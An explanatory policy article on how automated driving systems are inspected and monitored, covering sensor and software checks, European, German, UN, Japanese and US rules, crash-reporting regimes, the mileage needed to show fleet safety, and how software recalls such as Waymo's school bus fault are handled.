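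A periodic inspection can't test large parts of an automated driving system. An inspector can see a cracked lidar cover, but can't see which software is running or whether a clean camera points half a degree too far left. How well the system recognises pedestrians varies with the light and the scene. Some faults appear only in rare situations, such as when a school bus has its stop arms out.

Many of these faults are also the same in every car. Every vehicle in Waymo's construction-zone recall could have passed a brake test. Regulators can look for such faults when they approve the design, and later in the data that companies report from vehicles in service. A periodic inspection is better at finding individual cars that no longer match their approved design because of wear, damage, a bad repair, a missed update or tampering.

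### Four ways to inspect the driving system

| Method | What it can find | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data port | Faults the car has recorded, wrong software | A scan tool, plus the manufacturer's fault codes and approved versions |
| Measuring sensors against targets | A sensor that points the wrong way | A level floor, targets, wheel-alignment equipment and the permitted angles |
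| Simulating traffic on a test bench | A sensor that misses an object, or brakes that don't respond to one | Rollers, a radar simulator, screens and often a special test mode |
| A short drive | Serious failures of detection, steering or braking | A closed track, a dummy and a way to run the system there |

Reading the data port is the cheapest method. According to the European Commission (2026), a 2014 directive already requires inspection centres to have a suitable scan tool. The tool reads stored fault codes and a software identifier, which the inspector compares with the approved version. The inspector can also check for altered software using a short code that the car calculates from its files, since almost any change to the files changes the code. But altered software could return the expected code unless separate, secure hardware does the calculation.

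An owner can also erase the fault codes just before the test. American emissions inspectors therefore check whether the car has completed its self-tests since somebody last cleared its memory. If too many are incomplete, the car has to come back later. The same rule would work for a driving system.

A fault the car never recorded is a harder problem. Diesel cars monitor their own particle filters, but the monitoring often missed cracked or removed filters. Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany therefore began counting particles at the exhaust pipe in 2022 and 2023. The German limit is 250,000 particles per cubic centimetre.

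Measuring the sensors against targets doesn't rely on the car's own diagnosis. The method is similar to the static calibration that workshops do, except that the inspector only compares the result with a limit. Small misalignments are hard to measure this way. If a camera is off by one degree, a target 5 metres away appears 8.7 cm from its true position, which is easy to measure, but at 0.1 degrees the difference is only 8.7 mm. If the inspector parks a car with a 3-metre wheelbase so that its back wheels are 1 cm too far to one side, the car is turned by 0.19 degrees, nearly twice the misalignment being measured.

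The number of sensors adds to the difficulty. Waymo's Jaguars have 40 cameras, radars and lidars. At three minutes each, measuring them all would take two hours. If each measurement had a 1% chance of wrongly failing a good sensor, and the errors were independent, a third of perfectly sound cars would fail:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

An inspection would therefore need fairly generous limits, a second measurement of any sensor that fails, or a smaller selection of sensors.

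A test bench can check whether the car responds to what its sensors detect. The car "drives" on rollers while a simulator receives its radar signal and sends back an altered copy. Two calculations make an object seem real:

delay = 2 × distance ÷ speed of light

frequency shift = 2 × closing speed × radar frequency ÷ speed of light

The simulator imitates a stopped car 50 metres ahead by delaying the radar signal by a third of a microsecond. If the car on the rollers is doing 50 km/h and has a 77 GHz radar, the simulator also raises the signal's frequency by about 7,100 hertz. A screen can show the same stopped car to a camera. Lidar signals are harder to simulate because lidar sends out thousands of pulses in different directions. All the simulated signals must also match, or the driving system may detect a fault and not drive.

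Simulators like this are common in development laboratories, but no published figures seem to exist on how often an inspection bench passes a faulty self-driving car or fails a sound one. A regulator would need those error rates before making the test compulsory.

A car can also behave differently on a test bench than on the road. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured one of the company's models on the road and found nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the American limit, although the same car had met the standard on rollers. A special test mode for self-driving cars could make cheating easier, because the manufacturer would supply the software that detects the test.

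A short drive on a track avoids some of these problems, but it can't include many situations. If a car avoids a dummy in all ten runs, the inspector can be 95% confident only that it would fail less than 26% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 runs without a collision. At two minutes a run, testing that one situation would take about ten hours.

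Test results also depend on the situation. In 2019 the American Automobile Association tested automatic emergency braking on four ordinary cars. At 20 mph in daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs. When a child dummy came out from between two parked cars, they hit it in 89% of runs. The cars were working as designed, so hitting the dummy in one run would not have shown that a car was faulty. A short drive can therefore identify a car that doesn't respond at all, but it can't show much about how well the car drives in general.

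### The new European rules

The EU's current inspection directives date from 2014. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would update the periodic test and the roadside inspection of commercial vehicles. A European Parliament summary lists new tests for electric vehicles and driver-assistance systems, and annual inspections for older cars and vans.

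Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026). They dropped the annual inspections. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026) reported that cars and vans more than four years old will still need a test only every two years, though countries may require more frequent tests. Inspectors will also check driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. National authorities will be able to require an extra safety assessment after a major accident.

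The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, says the deal does the "bare minimum" (ETSC's *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026)). Its position paper, ETSC (2025), cited an estimate that the original proposal would prevent around 7,000 deaths and 65,000 serious injuries between 2026 and 2050. That is about 280 deaths a year, between 1% and 2% of the EU's current total. The deal will presumably prevent fewer, because it drops the annual tests for older cars that would have provided some of the benefit.

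The assessment after an accident could matter more for sensors than the two-year interval, because owners in the IIHS survey often reported faults after crash repairs. But national authorities may choose not to require the assessment, and a minor collision that shifts a radar mounted behind the bumper would probably not count as a major accident.

The deal's technical annexes will contain the details on software. One version in the June negotiating papers (Council of the EU, 2026) has inspectors evaluate "any relevant diagnostic trouble codes" and check for a valid software version. An earlier draft (Council of the EU, 2025) limits the codes to those manufacturers make available. A Council of the EU annex lists incorrect software as a defect in an electronic parking brake, alongside worn and missing parts.

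These changes are mostly about cars with a human driver. Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's type-approval rules for automated driving systems, has separate inspection provisions for driverless vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, an inspector must be able to check a failure warning signal, which shows whether the system reports that it is operational. The inspector must also be able to check through the data port that the system functions correctly and its software is intact.

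The second check applies only where the vehicle's design allows it and "the necessary data is made available", though manufacturers must supply the technical information for using the port. The regulation doesn't set a minimum score for functioning correctly, like the 58% required in the brake test.

The inspection provisions also don't require anyone to measure the angles of a vehicle's sensors, although this check could have a fixed threshold. To get type approval, the manufacturer must already declare how its sensors have to be installed, including critical tolerances such as the permitted angle. Giving inspectors those figures would provide a clear limit for the target test, at least for the most important sensors.

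### Who may see the data?

Independent inspectors need manufacturers' information to interpret what they read from a car. The International Motor Vehicle Inspection Committee (CITA), which represents inspection organisations, set out its members' requirements for a planned standard for a common interface in *Standardisation* (2017). The International Organization for Standardization published the first part of that standard in 2021. A common interface lets one tool communicate with many cars, but the inspector still has to know which codes are serious.

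The Commission's proposal, as published by EU Monitor, would let the Commission specify the information that manufacturers must provide, which may include fault codes, software versions and pictures of warning lights. The Economic and Social Committee also wanted a European framework for training and certifying inspectors, who can make only limited use of fault codes if they don't know what components such as lidar do.

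Driverless vehicles also keep an event log. Under the EU regulation, it records system failures, collisions, minimal risk manoeuvres, and requests to remote staff and their replies. An inspector could use it to find a car that keeps stopping for the same reason. The regulation recommends space for 2,500 entries, meant to cover six months, or about 14 a day. If a request and its reply each take one entry, seven requests a day alone would fill the log in six months. A busy robotaxi could therefore overwrite records of older faults before its next inspection.

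German law restricts access to stored data further. The ordinance on driverless vehicles, in the version on Verkehrslexikon, lets only the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the authority that approves operating areas collect the data vehicles must store under the ordinance. They may use it only to check that the operator meets the conditions of its approval. This protects passengers' privacy but appears to exclude the organisations that carry out inspections. A summary of faults without times or places would give inspectors most of what they need.

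### What German operators must inspect

Germany's ordinance requires three kinds of inspection:

| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every day before operation | A test drive, then checks of brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, safety electronics, sensors and mechanical safety systems | The operator's qualified staff |
| Every 90 days | An overall inspection that follows the manufacturer's operating manual | The operator's qualified staff |
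| Every six months | The official main inspection | A recognised testing organisation |

An ordinary German car has its first main inspection after three years and then one every two years. A taxi with a driver has one every year, and a driverless taxi needs two a year.

The staff responsible for the operator's own inspections need a master's certificate in vehicle mechanics, or an engineering or technical qualification and three years in the trade. They also need training from the manufacturer. They must sign a report of every maintenance job and overall inspection. The operator keeps the reports for six months and must then delete them. Six months seems too short, because the reports of a fault that returns every winter would be deleted before the next winter.

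These rules require a lot of skilled labour. Assuming the daily check takes 20 minutes per vehicle, a fleet of 100 needs about 33 hours of work every morning, or more than four full shifts. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom argues that a fixed 90-day inspection is disproportionate because the vehicles constantly diagnose themselves and already go through other inspections. It also considers the daily test drive unnecessary.

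Bitkom has a good case on the test drive, because a robotaxi that drove itself to the depot at night has just completed a fairly thorough one. The 90-day interval is easier to defend. Waymo's cars each average roughly 1,340 miles a week, or about 28,000 km in 90 days. An average German car drives around 25,000 km in the two years between main inspections, so for a car driven as much as Waymo's, the 90-day rule is no stricter by distance than the rule for private cars. An interval set in kilometres would be fairer to operators whose vehicles drive less, such as a small shuttle service.

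In the six-monthly inspection, testing organisations work from specifications that the manufacturer provides, according to *Entwurf eines Leitfadens für die §29 StVZO-Untersuchung für autonome Fahrzeuge nach AFGBV* (2024), a Lobbyregister entry by the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. An inspector who follows these specifications can find a car that doesn't match the design, but may miss a fault that the manufacturer didn't anticipate. The association has proposed a guide for these inspections, which its entry still described as a draft in May 2026, almost four years after the ordinance took effect.

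Inspectors also need a way to get vehicles without a steering wheel onto the brake rollers. The ordinance requires manufacturers to design vehicles that can use brake testers, lifts and inspection pits. A person can move the vehicle at walking pace with a remote control from up to 6 metres away. German inspectors normally begin a main inspection by driving the car at 8 km/h or more so that its electronics complete their self-tests. That is faster than walking pace, so a vehicle without a driver's seat would have to drive itself for this step.

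### Plans at the United Nations

A UN working group on periodic inspection is considering tests for driverless vehicles as part of its work for 2025 to 2027. It is also looking at electronic inspection and protection against tampering. At least 20 UN vehicle regulations contain inspection provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the group's papers, and the group's experts consider some of them inadequate. They plan to begin with proposals for two or three regulations and send the results to WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, for a decision.

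In May 2026 Russia proposed specific inspection rules for automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Provisions for periodical technical inspections of automated/autonomous vehicles* (2026). The proposed rules include common rules for reading data, functional tests with threshold limits, and methods that a qualified person can carry out with standard equipment and without taking the vehicle apart. These aims are sensible, but choosing the thresholds will be the difficult part.

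The group is still dealing with problems in ordinary brakes. Its examples include some vans and trucks with parking brakes that inspectors can't test on rollers, on plates or during a drive. On other vehicles, inspectors can't see the brake fluid without removing covers and screws. Designers can easily make a lidar hard to inspect too. Design approval therefore needs to include requirements for inspection, as it does in Germany.

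### Japan and the United States

Japan has gone further than most countries with electronic inspection. Inspectors have connected a scan tool to newer Japanese models during the compulsory test since October 2024, and to newer imported models since October 2025. The tool sends the car's fault codes to a government agency's server, which compares them with a list of codes that count as failures. The list covers brake control, automatic emergency braking, emissions equipment and automated driving systems.

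With a central list, every garage applies the same standard and no inspector has to interpret an obscure code. Owners pay only 400 yen (about $3) per inspection towards managing the data. But a sensor that points the wrong way would still pass if it didn't trigger a code.

In the United States, each state decides whether to inspect cars. A 2015 report by the federal Government Accountability Office found that only 16 states had periodic safety inspections. Texas, where several companies run driverless vehicles, stopped requiring safety inspections for non-commercial vehicles in January 2025. New York and Pennsylvania inspect cars every year.

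California and Arizona, where Waymo has most of its cars, test many petrol cars for emissions but have no general safety inspection. Local or state rules for taxis and other passenger services can add checks, but otherwise the condition of a robotaxi's brakes and sensors depends largely on the company. A European-style test would therefore be a much bigger change in California than in Germany, which already requires regular safety inspections.

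### Inspecting a driverless truck before it leaves

Large trucks are an exception because federal rules require a yearly inspection in every state. The trucking company's own mechanic may do it. Drivers must also be satisfied that a truck is safe before each trip, and police and state inspectors check trucks at weigh stations and on the roadside.

During a roadside inspection, the driver presses the brake pedal, switches on the lights and turns the wheel while the inspector looks underneath. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. In September 2022, the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, a group of North American enforcement officials and trucking companies, approved an alternative. The company's own staff inspect the truck before dispatch and at set intervals during the trip, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA approves new inspection regime for autonomous trucks* (2022).

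The staff take a 40-hour course from the Alliance and must pass an exam. An inspection lasts 30 to 40 minutes, and the truck must have no defects when it leaves. It can then bypass fixed inspection sites, but police may still stop it if they see a danger. TMC's *ACMV Inspection and Enforcement* (2021), a paper from the American trucking industry's maintenance council, describes the message a moving truck would send to officials. The message would confirm that the truck passed its inspection, that its driving system works and that it is within its operating domain.

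This is a stricter mechanical check than most trucks get. During the Alliance's three-day inspection campaign in 2025, officers took about 18% of inspected vehicles out of service, often for faulty brakes or tyres. A trained inspector at the depot should find most of these defects before the truck reaches a motorway.

A 35-minute inspection before every 240-mile trip would add about 15% to the four hours the trip takes at 60 mph. Companies get some of that time back when their trucks don't have to queue at weigh stations.

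The company also has a reason to pass its own trucks, because it earns nothing from a truck that fails. Officials could discourage it from passing defective trucks by stopping a few trucks at random and repeating the inspection. If 10% of a company's trucks left with defects, 20 random inspections would have an 88% chance of finding at least one defective truck.

A trained inspector checks the brakes and can look for a damaged sensor, but no person outside the truck independently confirms that the driving system works. The truck reports the system's status itself, so a truck with an unnoticed calibration fault would report no fault and bypass the weigh station.

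### Are periodic inspections obsolete?

The case for abandoning periodic inspections is fairly strong for ordinary cars. In a 2007 study of Norwegian cars, Peter Christensen and Rune Elvik found that inspections reduced technical defects but had no measurable effect on crashes. New Jersey ended its safety inspections for private cars in 2010, and Alex Hoagland and Trevor Woolley later found no significant rise in deaths from crashes involving vehicle failures. The Government Accountability Office cited estimates that component failures contribute to between 2% and 7% of crashes.

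A self-driving car also checks itself many times a second. If a fault appears at a random moment, an inspection every six months would find it three months later on average. In that time, a car driven as much as Waymo's would cover about 17,000 miles. So the inspection can't be the main protection against any fault the car can detect itself.

The studies of ordinary cars don't transfer easily to driverless ones, though. A human driver can feel a soft brake pedal and slow down, which may be one reason inspections prevent so few crashes. Component failures may also become a larger share of the crashes that remain. If they cause 4 in every 100 crashes today, and automation prevents 80% of the other 96 while maintenance stays the same, about 19 of those 96 would remain. Component failures would then cause 4 of 23 crashes, or 17%.

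CITA's *Strengthening the road safety aspects of the EU Roadworthiness Package* argues that self-diagnosis can't replace an impartial physical inspection. CITA's members sell inspections, just as Bitkom's members would save money if there were fewer of them. Even so, the diesel filters and the Volkswagen software are good evidence for CITA's view, because the cars' self-diagnosis missed broken filters and Volkswagen used its software to cheat. An earlier white paper, IAMTS and CITA's *Assuring regulatory compliance of connected and automated vehicle during their operational lifetime* (2023), accepts that there are several ways to test vehicles throughout their lives, depending on how much responsibility the manufacturer takes.

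How much an outside inspection adds also depends on who owns the vehicle. A robotaxi company has its own technicians and could lose its permit, so random checks of a sample of its cars might be enough. A private owner might fit a cheap windscreen, skip a calibration or pay somebody to unlock a feature. German law forbids the keeper of a driverless vehicle to activate automated functions later without approval. Enforcing that rule requires someone to check the software, and for private cars the periodic inspection may be the only time anyone independent does so.

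CITA also wants inspectors to test the self-diagnosis. They could do this by covering a camera or lidar and trying to start a driverless trip. German rules already require a vehicle to monitor the equipment it needs for driving and to enter a minimal risk condition if a fault makes driving unsafe. The inspector would need a list of the sensors the vehicle can't safely drive without, but no expensive test bench. Like a brake test, this would give a clear pass or fail within a few minutes. A vehicle can easily detect a fully covered camera, so inspectors should also use a film that blurs the image slightly. They would still have to measure the sensors' angles separately.

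## How is safety watched between inspections?

A driverless taxi in Germany can drive for six months between official inspections, and one in California may never be officially inspected. Regulators therefore depend on *in-service monitoring*, the continuous collection and reporting of safety data from vehicles on the road. The vehicle records an event, the company's staff classify it and report it to an authority, and officials then ask questions, order a change or take no further action.

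### From a collision to a recall

In October 2026 a Waymo car in Atlanta turned into a one-way street and stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way. As the truck turned off, its trailer hit the side of the car. The Waymo passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries, according to the company's report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

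California DMV rules require the car to automatically record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision and store it in a form nobody can alter. They also require the company to keep the data for three years.

People have to classify the event. At Waymo, a remote agent confirms the collision, and someone then works out whether the law requires a report and how soon. The Atlanta crash required a fast report because the passenger went to hospital, even though the Waymo car wasn't moving. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, each report takes engineers, managers and lawyers about two hours in total. The agency expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems each year. Including updates, the reporting takes about 11,100 hours a year, equivalent to between five and six full-time jobs across the industry.

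NHTSA's expected number of crashes looks high compared with the 927 reported crashes that the California State Assembly paper counts for the year to June 2026. NHTSA may be allowing for much larger fleets over the next three years.

NHTSA investigators look for patterns in the information they receive. They identified 16 crashes of cars that used a driving system from Avride, a robotaxi developer. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles' paths, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, or hit objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 6 May 2026 and received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles for a software update on 20 August, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. One of the crashes happened in December 2025, so the process from crash to recall took at least eight months. During that time,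 the cars had safety monitors in the driver's seat, whom a driverless fleet would not have.

### What the federal order requires

NHTSA collects crash reports under a standing general order issued in 2021 and last amended in June 2025. The order covers crashes in which the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if anyone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was struck, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle needed a tow. Less serious crashes that damage property go into a report due in the middle of the following month. These include crashes where the damage will probably exceed $1,000 and those where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

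Companies used to have to report the worst crashes within one day. NHTSA extended the deadline because companies had to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also says that most companies contact it directly about serious crashes anyway. After considering 14 comments, the agency decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged. One of them, Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, called mandatory incident reporting essential to NHTSA's safety work.

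NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require companies to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. This is a serious gap because nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone. A company with ten times as many crashes as its rival may have driven twenty times as far, which would make its crash rate half as high.

### California drops disengagement reports

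Until 2026, companies testing in California sent the DMV a yearly count of disengagements, meaning times when the driving system switched off or a test driver took over. Newspapers often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. The rankings were misleading because a company could rise in them by testing on easy roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the counts mixed failures with precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies had also asked for a narrower measure.

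The April 2026 rules replaced the yearly count with several reports. If NHTSA withdraws its order, California will still require crash reports on the same terms.

| Report to the DMV | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | None | None |
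| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Immobilisations | None | Monthly | Quarterly |

A *system failure* is a malfunction or loss of performance that stops the automated driving system from driving reliably, so that the test driver takes over. The company must report every one, even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. But if the test driver takes over because a working system misread a police officer's signal, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old count would have included that takeover, so the change may hide some useful evidence, even though it got rid of a bad ranking.

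A *hard-braking event* has to meet three conditions under the California DMV testing rules:

- The speed limit is 35 mph or higher.
- The car slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
- Its speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph.

That is roughly half the acceleration of gravity. A car braking this hard from 35 mph would stop in about 25 metres. The company also reports what the system braked for, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing, which lets an official estimate how close the car came to a collision:

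time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second has two seconds before it hits. If the company enters "no recognized object", the car may have braked for nothing, which puts the driver behind at risk. A study cited in the Assembly paper found that 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

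The speed condition excludes most streets in San Francisco, where limits are usually lower. The braking rule also applies only to testing permits. A company submits a year of braking events when it first applies for a deployment permit, but after that its commercial fleet does not have to report them regularly. The DMV will therefore receive this data from a developer with ten test cars and not from Waymo's paid service, which could supply far more of it. Extending the rule to commercial fleets would be an easy improvement.

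The DMV can demand video, the software version and a list of all similar incidents after a credible report from another agency or the public, including a post on social media. A company that doesn't respond can lose its permit.

### Reporting in Europe and at the United Nations

As adopted in 2022, the EU's type-approval regulation for automated driving systems requires manufacturers to report more than crashes. They must notify the authorities without delay of a safety-critical event, such as a collision that injures someone, report within a month any problem they have to fix, and submit a summary every year. Reportable events include driving outside the operating domain and failing to reach a minimal risk condition when one is needed. The draft UN regulation also includes in-service monitoring and reporting, but these duties are not yet in force.

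The EU-funded project CERTAIN is designing a system to collect and assess this kind of data. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the system should follow vehicles through software updates, sensor wear and changes in use, which periodic inspections were not designed to assess. The project has drawn up requirements with input from carmakers and approval authorities. In April 2026 it described this kind of assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational" and was still preparing its proposals for governance and for a link with periodic inspections. No results yet show whether the system would catch a fault sooner than existing methods.

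### How many miles would show that a fleet is safe?

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare to give an early warning. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which gives a simple rule for a fleet that has had no deaths:

95% upper limit on the death rate ≈ 3 ÷ miles driven

To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, this would take 62 weeks. At its more recent 6 million, it would take 42. Each death raises the requirement:

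| Deaths so far | Miles needed | Time at 6 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 42 weeks |
| 1 | 395 million | 66 weeks |
| 2 | 525 million | 87 weeks |
| 3 | 646 million | 108 weeks |

Even a fleet twice as safe as the average could easily fail this test. Its expected number of deaths over 250 million miles would be 1.5, and it would have only a 22% chance of having none.

By the Assembly's count, companies had reported two deaths to NHTSA by June 2026. One was probably from the January 2025 crash in San Francisco, in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The calculation counts that death even though the Waymo was not moving. Waymo had published a total of 127 million driverless miles by September 2025 and has probably passed 300 million since. That would be enough if there had been no deaths in crashes involving its cars. If both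 deaths were in such crashes, it would need 525 million miles and is still well short.

The software also changes in the meantime. If Waymo replaced it every month, each version would drive about 26 million miles. A month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 11.5 per 100 million miles, nearly ten times the national average. Adding the months together assumes that each new version is at least as safe as the last, which is part of what the regulator wants to find out.

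### Near misses and violations

Changes in safety can be detected sooner by tracking less serious events, which are more common. Suppose a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week normally has one injury crash per million miles, or six a week. An update that doubled the rate would cause about 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in only 2% of weeks, so the company should notice quickly. But a test fleet that drives 50,000 miles a week would take 20 weeks on average to have its first injury crash, so a small fleet needs to track more frequent events, such as near misses.

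The evidence that near misses predict crashes comes mostly from human drivers. In 2010 Feng Guo and colleagues analysed data from 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors, which recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Crashes and near-crashes tended to rise and fall together. In 2012 Bruce Simons-Morton and colleagues found that hard braking and sharp turns by 42 newly licensed teenagers in one month helped to predict a crash or near-crash in the next. Given a month with a crash or near-crash and a month without one, their model ranked the first as riskier 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the events it predicted were near-crashes, so the study is weaker evidence about crashes.

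A teenager often brakes hard after noticing a danger late, but an automated driving system may brake hard because it is cautious or has detected something that isn't there. It won't brake at all for something it fails to detect. For example, Waymo's cars drove into the Highway 101 construction closure without hitting anything (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A crash count would have missed the incident, and a braking count probably would have too.

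Violations are a better signal of errors like these. A car that repeatedly drives through closed lanes will eventually encounter a road worker. The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving because of the "recurring incursions", without waiting for a collision. NHTSA's school bus inquiry, described in International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), is also about illegal passing rather than crashes.

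There is still little evidence on how well hard braking or violations predict crashes in automated fleets. California will soon have braking, collision and mileage data for the same test fleets, so the DMV could check whether those that brake hard more often per mile later crash more often.

### Company figures and independent critics

In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. An earlier study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims, which are harder for a company to define in its own favour. Waymo had two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

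In its own later comparison, the IIHS found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026). This is the most convincing of the three results because the institute has no stake in Waymo. The percentages differ partly because the studies count different kinds of events. The IIHS also concluded that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

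Robotaxis can look safer or more dangerous depending on which human crash figures they are compared with. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of American crashes that only damage property are not reported to the police, whereas a robotaxi company must report a scrape that causes $1,000 of damage. An uncorrected comparison with police records therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Comparing them with the national average makes them look better, because that average includes drunk drivers, old cars and unlit country roads.

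A good average can also hide a specific fault. Perez (2026) reported in *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* that Waymo's safety record was improving in October 2026, with some caveats. A month later, the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways.

Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise, are more disputed. The company says the system has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In a newsletter critique, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes are rising faster than miles and cites more city driving as a reason. Crashes with airbag deployments rose 186% in a year on city streets, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536. City streets accounted for 44% of these crashes and, according to Tesla, up to 42% of miles. If the figures cover the same driving, the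 rate of these crashes per mile is about the same on both kinds of road, so the move into cities explains little of the rise. Neither set of figures shows how the software would perform without a driver ready to correct it.

All these studies depend at least partly on what companies disclose. Cruise's first federal reports on its October 2023 crash did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Those sums were small for a General Motors subsidiary, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more.

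A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report from the public: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the written account of what happened. Tesla did this for its early robotaxi crashes, while Waymo leaves its accounts public. Waymo's openness therefore exposes it to more detailed criticism. It is hard to see why a description of a collision on a public street should be a trade secret, though companies may fairly keep technical details secret.

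Neither NHTSA nor California requires companies to report miles by software version, so publishing the version alone wouldn't be enough to compare releases. Breaking down the mileage report by version would help outsiders see whether an update had made the cars worse.

### Who reads the reports?

Fewer than two full-time staff could read even 5,425 crash reports a year, at half an hour each. Investigating the crashes takes much longer and requires engineers who can interpret sensor logs and tell a misjudgement from a broken part.

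NHTSA may not have enough staff to monitor self-driving vehicles. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2023 that the agency often missed its own deadlines for defect investigations. The Financial Times reported that job cuts in early 2025 removed about 4% of the agency's staff and a larger share of its small automation office. It may have hired more people since, but the growth in robotaxis has added to its work.

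California has a similar problem on a smaller scale. According to Covington, it can rely on outside experts for safety cases, under contracts meant to settle companies' worries about confidentiality. But the new braking and failure reports will need the same expertise every month. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also provides for specialist inspectors, who will investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do.

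A small team could still check whether companies report honestly by sampling the raw data. If a company left 5% of its hard-braking events out of its reports, an official who randomly picked 60 hard-braking events from the vehicles' logs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one unreported event.

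## Does a software update repair the fault?

A mechanic can replace a worn brake pad and measure the new one. That repairs one car, and the pads on other cars wear at their own pace. A fault in a driving system's behaviour is in every car that runs the same software. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer may estimate that only a few per cent of the cars have the bad part, whereas Waymo has put the share at 100% in its recall reports.

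A robotaxi operator can correct a fault across its whole fleet within days with one software update. In ordinary American recalls, roughly a quarter to a third of cars never get the repair because their owners don't bring them in. But a software update can also give every car a new fault, and no gauge will show whether it has repaired the old one.

### From a log to a new release

Engineers start by reproducing the fault. They run the car's recorded data through the same software version to see whether it makes the same decision. If it does, they can trace the cause, which determines the correction needed. For example, a car that drove past a school bus may have failed to detect the stop arm, or it may have detected the arm but given something else priority.

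Engineers then change the software and replay the incident in a simulator. This is difficult, and the result is only as reliable as the simulator, because the recording shows the street only from where the car actually went. If the new version stops ten metres earlier, the simulator has to construct the view from there and work out what the driver behind would have done.

The company next does *regression testing*, running the new version through a library of old scenarios to find out whether the change has broken anything that used to work. For example, a car that now waits longer for school buses might also wait indefinitely behind a parked one. The tests can reveal only the faults they check for. A test that ends once the car has stopped for a bus would pass a car that sets off again three seconds later.

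In a *staged release*, the company installs the new version on a few cars and watches them before installing it on the rest. If something goes wrong, it can return those cars to the old version. After the release, staff keep checking the fleet's data for the fault. If the fault is a safety defect, the company must also notify the regulator, which it may do after finishing the repair.

### The school bus recall

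A software update introduced Waymo's school bus fault. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its driving system already had a feature to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A version released on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With that version, a car could stop for a school bus, classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

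Waymo deployed the version broadly in mid-September, and the first event it knows of happened on 22 September. The smaller early stage of the release had apparently not exposed the fault, which isn't surprising given how rarely the fault led to a citation. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so there was one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, if 5% of the fleet runs a new version for a week, it covers 100,000 miles and has an 8% chance of getting at least one such citation. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 36 weeks.

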